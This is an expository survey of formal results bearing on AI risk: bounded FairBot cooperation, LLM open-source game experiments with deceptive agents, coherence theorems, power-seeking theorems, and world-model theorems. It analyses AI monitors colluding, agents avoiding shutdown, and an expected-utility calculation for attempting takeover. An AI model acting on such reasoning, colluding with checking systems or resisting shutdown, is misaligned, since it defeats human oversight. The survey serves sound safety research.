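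Part of Levine's problem concerns a hidden lemma in Critch's proof. The argument relies on some functions eventually overtaking others, and the proof system must be able to prove that they do. Levine asks mathematicians to show that a specific system can prove this, and then to use a repaired version of the argument to calculate k̂. The cooperation result itself looks secure. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a concrete proof system and gives a machine-checked proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate for every large enough k.

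Even a modest limit on proof length could make the search impractical. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes programs that try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With only two symbols, there are about 10^301,030 strings of a million characters. The paper points out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a designer could put the right proof first and both programs would cooperate almost immediately. But this helps only when there is a proof to find. Against an opponent that always defects, the program would still have to try every string before giving up, unless its designer let it stop early, for example after finding a proof that the opponent defects.

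Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary computer if they used a smarter search. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues still describe the search as computationally impractical, and work out what programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Critch's theorem therefore shows that a finite search need not fail, but does not show whether any real machine could finish the search in time.

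Simulation can achieve something similar, but it leaves programs slightly exploitable. Levine describes programs that usually simulate their opponent but sometimes act without doing so, which prevents an endless regress. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time and otherwise copy whatever its simulated opponent does. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations has an average length of 20 and always ends in cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. However, such a program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

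### Surprises among bounded programs

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. A short enough proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a proof-searching program of this kind would do against its own copy. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% wrongly expected the search to run out without finding a proof.

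Critch and colleagues also made a mistake about their program DIMCID, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" and defects if it finds one. In an exercise they marked as easy, they asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues refute this answer with Löb's theorem. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID will defect. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, and since a false condition implies anything, DIMCID can prove that its cooperation implies the opponent's defection, so it defects. Because a short proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists for large k. DIMCID therefore exploits an opponent that never defects, through the same error that led the agent to take five dollars instead of ten.

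Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a system whose axioms treat the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike. Swapping the labels in any proof gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD. The two programs must therefore do opposite things, and since DUPOC is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects. The result doesn't cover less symmetrical proof systems, where proofs about cooperation and defection might differ in length.

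No one has yet proved the 2014 claim that all the theorems have bounded versions, and some of the results may not carry over to bounded programs at all. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. To tell them apart, it sometimes has to use a stronger set of axioms to prove that another program's proof search will fail. A bounded program can only raise its limit on proof length instead. A proof that no proof of at most k characters exists might itself need more than k characters, and nobody knows how many more. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. For similar reasons, Duclaux and colleagues cannot determine the outcome for several pairs of fully specified programs that always halt.

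### Whether the agents are realistic

In 2016 Soares credited Critch with answering the question "Can realistic non-identical agents unexploitably cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas?" Programs that halt are more realistic than formulas that stand for infinite searches. But in the same document, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. He argued that studying logic was still useful, because if a method doesn't work, a rough approximation probably won't either. This may be a good reason to study how self-reference goes wrong, but it doesn't imply that approximations of a method that works will also work.

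Critch and colleagues give a more direct argument. Their proofs require an agent that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. But FairBot also follows a fixed rule to cooperate once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, and an agent could have all three abilities without following that rule.

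FairBot's safety also depends on never being wrong about its opponent. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 0.8 when q is 0.9. This version allows for randomness in the programs' actions but not for mistakes in their reasoning.

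The theorem also assumes that each agent can read the other's code. Someone with a copy of a large neural network can read all its weights and still be unable to prove much about its behaviour. Often an outsider can only question the system and see its answers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that have only partial information about their opponents. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the opponent noticing, the pure equilibria produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. For example, a company that lets a rival test its AI system on certain inputs could still submit a system that behaves differently on all the others.

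The paper also reports calculations for eight possible programs, with transparency ranging from 0 (no information about which program the opponent is) to 1 (complete information). In one set of calculations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they were facing a suitable opponent. At a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The exact threshold depends on the choice of programs, and these programs still rely on impractical proof searches. With partial information, even the FairBot-like program can be exploited.

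Cooperation that is safe for the programs may be bad for people. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work. If these systems cooperated with one another, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

### Experiments with language models

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. Analysing code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models can read code much more flexibly, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they predict what a program will do.

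Researchers gave models 239 Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84.2% of the time when meaningless strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Models have improved much since then, but even a much lower error rate would not give FairBot's guarantee. The task was also easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was simple and did not read code.

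In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The experimenters told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The experiment had ten runs of ten stages each. At each stage, each agent wrote a new program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code while playing.

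The programs used this ability most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many became variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The agents themselves still responded to their opponents. After the first stage, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's automated judge classed only 9.9% of the agents' strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second, coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

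These results are weak evidence about the original problem. The programs played repeated games, where a player can punish defection in a later round, so cooperation doesn't require reading code. The decline in code-reading suggests that the programs mostly relied on this older solution. A closer test would have the programs play a single round against an opponent they had never played before.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, including conditions such as when to cooperate, and a language model interprets them. These strategies are much easier to read than neural networks or long programs, but players have to rely on the model's interpretation instead of a proof. The paper also describes a 2026 benchmark in which language models that were better at reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games. An agent that reasons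 well enough to find FairBot's proof may still not act as FairBot does.

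## Theorems about coherent preferences and power-seeking: assumptions and quantifiers

The theorems about FairBot concern programs that follow one fixed rule. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI need a more general result, that capable agents of almost any kind will behave in a certain way. People often support these arguments with two groups of theorems, one about power and one about *coherence*, which is roughly whether an agent's preferences work together instead of against one another.

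Few critics dispute the proofs. Some deny that AI systems satisfy a theorem's premises. Others object to its *quantifier*, the word, such as "every" or "most", that specifies how many cases it covers. Some reject the bridging claim that connects the theorem to the argument about AI, because a word such as "power" has a narrower meaning in the theorem.

### From axioms to exploitation

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem from four axioms about choices between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

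1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same chance of Z.
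4. **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent acts as though it maximises expected utility, meaning that we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10. A lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst has an average utility of 7, so the agent prefers it to getting the middle outcome, with a utility of 6, for certain.

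The informal claim about AI is that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, meaning that in some situation it will follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The claim is plausible for an agent that prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. If it pays a cent for each swap, it loses 3 cents each time it returns to its original flavour. The argument continues that advanced agents will avoid such losses and will therefore maximise expected utility. Many people then infer that these agents will also seek resources and resist being shut down.

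In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people had cited for this claim and found that none of them implies it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor a similar one by Savage involves exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest to supporting the claim. It implies that an undominated policy must maximise expected utility, but only if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

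### An agent with a gap in its preferences

Completeness assumes more than that an agent will choose something when it has to. There are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out this second attitude, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

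Suppose an agent owns option A. It prefers A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. It faces two choices and knows about both in advance.

1. It can keep A, or give it up and move on to the second choice.
2. If it moves on, it can take either A− or B.

The agent's preferences allow it to give up A and, once it has, to take A−. If it does both, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

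The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, it must not take A−, so it takes B. This doesn't conflict with its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−.

The rule is also safe more generally, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could force it to act against a preference only by forbidding B when it prefers B to C. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

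The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness by arguing that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. On this view, having turned down A is no reason to avoid A−. Thornley replies that even if rationality required this, a prediction about AI would have to assume that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. They have a good reason not to, since remembering those options protects them from loss.

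Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the informal claim, specifically to its use of "any", but not to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because the agent violates the theorem's first axiom, completeness. The objection to the argument about AI is that it assumes advanced systems will have complete preferences, which nobody has shown.

### Markets without a utility function

In *Why subagents?*, Wentworth had already described a familiar system of this kind, a financial market, which can be impossible to exploit even though no single utility function describes it. For example, a market might have only two traders, Ana and Ben, who accept a change only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Outcome A is worth 5 to Ana and 2 to Ben, A− is worth 4 and 1, and B is worth 2 and 5.

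Ana blocks a move from A to B, and Ben blocks a move from B to A, so if the market had a utility function, A and B would have equal utility. The market does move from A− to A, so A− would have lower utility than A, and therefore than B. But Ana also blocks a move from A− to B, so no utility function fits. Nobody can take the market's money by leading it through a cycle of trades, because no trade it accepts makes either trader worse off.

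Thornley points out that this rule also has a weakness. Suppose the market is at A and could trade A for B, then B for A+, which is better than A for both traders. Ana blocks the first trade, so the market stays at A. The traders could avoid this by voting on the whole plan. A similar problem arises when they don't know which offer will arrive. Suppose two offers are equally likely. Ana would gain 2 and Ben would lose 1 from the first, and the reverse would happen with the second. If the traders veto whichever offer arrives, they gain nothing, but if they agree beforehand to accept either, each gains 0.5 on average.

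With this agreement, the traders act as an agent maximising the sum of their utilities would. Similar reasoning led Wentworth and David Lorell to argue that agents with preferential gaps play dominated strategies after all. Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which presents theorems about how such agents can avoid dominated strategies. These theorems matter to Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. An agent with a gap between two outcomes need not give up anything to get one instead of the other.

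The remaining disagreement is about how much of the gap in the agent's preferences persists. An agent that must remember what it turned down has fewer permissible choices over time and may end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Participants in the debate call this *trammelling*. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the first step. The commenter accepted that the agent is safe from exploitation, but disputed the bridging claim that such an agent still has the sort of gap that would make it willing to shut down.

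### What remains of the coherence argument

Several commenters thought that Thornley's title went too far. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems don't meet the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument about AI works. Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, but either the theorems in question don't exist or they don't support the conclusion about AI.

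Another commenter argued that preferences are only patterns in behaviour, and that an agent that remembers its past choices will, after enough of them, look from outside as though it had complete preferences. Thornley answered with the example of the ice-cream trader. If the agent cares only about flavours, it is wasting money, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. To predict behaviour, the coherence argument already needs an assumption about what the agent's preferences are about. Given that assumption, an observer can see that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

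One commenter pointed out that following the rule also requires an agent to remember every option it has refused, which takes memory it might put to better use. But maximising expected utility takes resources too, and another commenter suggested that an advanced system might leave its preferences incomplete because completing them would take too much computation.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) had already drawn a more modest conclusion, that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent. This is consistent with Thornley's example, because a system that keeps losing money for nothing has a reason to change. The conclusion leaves open how strong the pressure is and whether it ever produces complete preferences.

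*Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the informal claim precise, proves that it is false in general, and considers variations that might be true. This resembles lemma-incorporation. The complete class theorem already assumes completeness explicitly, so the hard part is finding a weaker condition that real systems are likely to meet.

Another approach is to test whether AI models satisfy the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes evaluating models with representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that if a model's choices satisfy the axioms, some objective would explain them. Experiments can then test the premise that critics reject, although a model that satisfies the axioms in one set of choices may violate them in another.

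### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other arguments concern what an agent will do if it maximises some goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known statement of *instrumental convergence*. This is the thesis that some things, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Other writers have added power to the list.

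Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into theorems. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. A *reward function* R lists these rewards. The agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. Let V*(s) be the total it gets from state s by following the best policy. The formal measure of power, which Turner and colleagues write as POWER, is

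POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is the average reward per step that an agent could get from s if we don't know what it will be rewarded for.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hall. From the hall it must go into Room 1 or Room 2, where it remains. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hall has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

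Now suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of the six possible orders.

| Shutdown | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the hall |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the hall |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the hall |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the hall |

The general proof starts with any reward function for which shutting down is best and swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and Room 1. The highest reward is now in Room 1, so entering the hall is best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so for every one that favours shutdown there is another that favours the hall. Shutdown can therefore never be best for a majority of reward functions. In this example it is best for only a minority, because Room 2 is an extra option with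 no counterpart on the shutdown side. With 999 rooms instead of two, only one in a thousand orderings of the rewards would favour shutdown.

By "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues mean that, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of rearranging those rewards favour keeping options open as favour the alternative. The theorem doesn't imply that most of the reward functions engineers would write, or most of the goals training would produce, favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

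Agents also don't always tend to move towards states with more POWER. Turner had once hoped to prove that they do, but in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he softened an earlier claim because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological". A critic's example is a car on a one-way street with four places where it can stop for good, the last of which is a shutdown state. The first place has the most POWER because all four options are still available there. But for three quarters of the rearrangements, the best place is further on, so the car should give up some POWER and drive ahead. Turner and colleagues prove the same point with a graph in which the action that seeks more POWER is the best one only a third of the time. Their result about shutdown still applies to the street, since the last place is best for only a quarter of the rearrangements.

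### Agents that are not optimal

The theorems in the 2019 paper assume optimal policies, which trained AI systems rarely follow. Turner and colleagues raise this objection themselves and point out that it also affects the meaning of POWER. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They also describe an environment where one route leads to more final states than another, but two of those states can be reached only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). An agent that had to discover these actions by trial and error would have more real control on the other route.

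In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of choosing is retargetable if changing its target reliably changes the choice. Suppose an agent accepts any final state with a reward of at least 2 and picks among the acceptable ones at random. In the first four rows of the table, it is equally likely to shut down or enter the hall, and in the last two it always enters the hall. So it sometimes favours the hall and never favours shutdown, although it doesn't try to get the best outcome. An agent that always shuts down, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

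This is a substantial repair, because an agent need not be perfect to be easy to redirect. But the quantifier is unchanged, so the new theorems still concern most rearrangements of a target, not the target that a particular system has. In a forum exchange, Elstner and another participant agreed that Turner's results are about selecting from a collection of possible agents, which is weaker than showing that a given agent will probably seek power.

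### Goals that are not random

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems leave out designers' choices. People want to know what will happen given the choices engineers are likely to make, and the theorems show at most that engineers should use some judgement. Thorstad accepts that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but says that its difficulty must be argued for separately.

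Thorstad develops the point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of these values would make a crime the best option. Adding crimes to the list would increase that share without making the person any more likely to commit one. The rearranged values belong to other possible people, and it is not just luck that this person doesn't have them.

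Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how we draw the graph. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are still two rooms, 98% of the rearrangements favour Dreamland.

The theorem remains true in this case, so its defenders could conclude that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one state and in another, so it would assign those states similar rewards. This reply is better, but it implies that some rearrangements are much more realistic than others, which also undermines the original count. AIXI's dependence on a programming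 language is a similar problem, since a choice that seems to be about notation determines which possibilities carry the most weight.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answered these objections to the quantifier by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals, and proved under further simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown if it can choose to do so in a new situation. This is closer to the informal problem, because training limits which goals an agent can have. But many goals may fit the same training and differ only in unfamiliar situations, so the result still depends on how likely the agent is to learn each one.

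Experiments give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Training had left its goal open in the way Krakovna and Kramár assume. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that capable models trained on a wide range of text are less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a system can describe the right action without being disposed to take it.

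Another difficulty is that a trained system may not adopt the reward function used in training as its goal. Thorstad raised this in 2024, and Turner had argued in 2022 that reward shapes what a system learns without necessarily being what it pursues. This is an objection to the bridging claim that the theorem's reward function represents the agent's goal.

### How much follows from random desires

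Even if an agent's goals were random, Bostrom's conclusion might not follow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

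Gallow finds that if Sia's desires are random, she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, or that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. The tendency to leave less to chance can be quite small. Suppose Sia has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are coin tosses between other outcomes. If her desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, she chooses the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Desires about similar outcomes are unlikely to be independent in practice, so this kind of calculation is open to the same objection as counting rearrangements. The finding about preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler,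 argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he doubts that coherence arguments establish this. He compares positions by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from each, and defines having more power in three ways.

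Under the first definition, one position has more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because the extra lottery might be useful and the agent can ignore it if it isn't. Under the second definition, the more powerful position also lets the agent improve slightly on every lottery available from the other position, by moving some probability from any outcome to any other. The agent is then certain to choose the more powerful position, unless it values all outcomes equally.

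This second result doesn't depend on random goals. The proof works for every goal that ranks at least one outcome above another, so objections to the word "most" don't apply to it. But few real choices meet the condition it assumes because, as Tarsney says, almost every choice gives up some possibilities. For an agent that cares how it became powerful, being rich after a robbery and being rich after honest work are different outcomes, and robbing a bank rules out the second.

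Tarsney's third definition allows someone to relabel the outcomes before comparing the positions, as Turner and colleagues do. It applies more widely but has weaker consequences. Suppose that going up gives an agent three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus another. But under the original labels, the extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), appeals only to agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would go down even without it. Half of randomly chosen agents have that preference, so agents are no more likely to go down than up.

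### From power to disempowerment

The most serious objection is to an inference people draw from the theorems, which treats POWER as representing power over people. In the theorem, an agent has POWER if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and as Thorstad points out, this is equally true of an agent whose goal is to save the whales. The table above contains no people, so it can't show that the agent would take anything from them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

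Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe works only if agents seek power to an extreme degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals.

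Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have to give up few possibilities. How much it would risk still depends on its goals. Suppose its utilities run from 0 to 1, and an attempt to take control would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If it expects 0.5 from leaving things as they are, it should try whenever the chance of failure is below 50%. If it expects 0.99, it should try only when that chance is below 1%. The theorems don't establish which of these agents is more like the systems that people will build.

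## Theorems about world models: what the word model means in the proof

The agents in the power-seeking theorems already know how their actions change the world. Other theorems concern whether a capable agent must know this. The informal claim is that anything that acts well in a complicated world must contain a model of it. If so, engineers cannot build a general AI system that lacks one, and safety researchers might be able to extract the model and check where the system's plans would lead. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term "model" ambiguous even among specialists, who apply it to learned simulators, video generators and much else.

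### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have shown that anyone designing a regulator must build a model. They also hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", since a brain regulates its owner's chances of survival.

In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's *entropy*, or average uncertainty. For example, a controller might heat a house when the weather outside is cold, cool it when the weather is hot, and otherwise do nothing. If this always keeps the house at 20°C, the entropy is zero.

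1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that have different outcomes.
2. It may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Always using the same heater is simpler and changes nothing that matters.

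The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state. This is all "model" means in the theorem. The controller's model is a table with three rows, one for each kind of weather. If the walls were so thick that the house stayed at 20°C by itself, the best rule would be to do nothing in any weather, and that rule would count as a model too. A controller that tossed a coin to choose between identical heaters would not be a model, but one that always used the left heater would be.

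Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, which contradicts the "every" in their title, though they call these regulators unnecessarily complex. They also noticed the many available definitions of a model, and worried that "one could make practically any assertion one likes" and make it true by adjusting the definitions. They thought they had avoided this, but their theorem depends on stretching the concept of a model, and in this case the theorem's own defenders stretched it.

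### Adding memory and a choice of tasks

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out another problem. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He first considers a regulator that has only evidence about the state. The simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it had used the evidence to calculate a probability for each possible state, and then used only those probabilities. But a regulator could behave this way without calculating them.

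To get a stronger conclusion, Wentworth splits the regulator's information into two parts. The regulator sees some evidence, stores a note about it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. Suppose a controller's afternoon readings A, B, C and D imply frost chances of 90%, 90%, 60% and 20%. If the only possible decision is whether to run the heater, which is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 50%, the note needs just two values, one for A, B and C and another for D. If the controller might instead have to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worthwhile only above 75%, the note must also distinguish C from A and B, so it needs three values, one for each probability.

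Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores as little information as it can. It also assumes that any two different sets of probabilities would lead to different choices in at least one decision that might come up. The stored note then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence.

This is much closer to what people mean by a model. The variety of decisions excludes a regulator that always does the same thing, and the limit on storage excludes one that saves a complete log of its readings. A log would contain all the relevant information, but nobody would call it a model of the weather. But the theorem doesn't restrict the form of the note. The three values could be red, green and blue, and the controller could look up what to do for each colour. In the comments on *Fixing The Good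 Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth wrote that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, so in his own terms he had not yet found the True Name of a model.

A commenter also objected to entropy as a measure of success. If a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator can make the outcome perfectly predictable by never cleaning them. Wentworth's theorem uses expected utility instead, which avoids this problem. Wentworth replied that someone could choose an outcome variable whose entropy falls as results improve, but agreed that the 1970 proof doesn't cover his construction.

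### Recovering probabilities from choices

Later theorems do not require the agent to be optimal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that keeps performing well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm until somebody starts adjusting the needle by hand. An agent that copes with both situations has to treat the barometer as a sign of storms and not a cause.

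*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on their errors.

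A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain room and then pressing a switch, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth n or less,

the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) · the best possible chance of success.

If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would. The researchers then recover each probability by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens 65% of the time when a robot pushes it.

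1. Ask the robot either to push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or to push it ten times and have it open more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative.
2. When r is 6, the first alternative has a 49% chance of success and the second has a 51% chance. When r is 7, the chances are 74% and 26%.
3. Start with r at 0 and increase it. An ideal robot chooses "more than r" until r reaches 7, then switches to "at most r".
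4. Divide 7 by the ten pushes to get an estimate of 0.7. More pushes would give a more accurate estimate.

An imperfect robot might switch when r is 6, because the two alternatives are then almost equally likely to succeed. It could not switch when r is 5 unless δ were at least about 0.67. So a limit on the agent's failures also limits the error in the estimate. If the true probability is P, the theorem guarantees that the error is at most

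√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with δ at 0.1, this bound is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one, the error is at most about 0.02 when n is 10,001. For a rare event with P at 0.001, the error could be nearly five times P when n is 101 and δ is 0.1, so the agent might be competent without knowing whether the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next step. Such an agent may know that pushing the door works better than pulling it, but it doesn't need to know how often either works.

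In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### How capable the agent has to be

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call this class of goals unnatural. A robot that does well at the either-or goals is in effect good at betting on how often the door will open, so unsurprisingly its bets reveal the odds. Richens and colleagues' partial answer is that their proof needs only a small set of these goals, which a truly general agent should be able to manage. But an agent could be very useful without being general in this sense.

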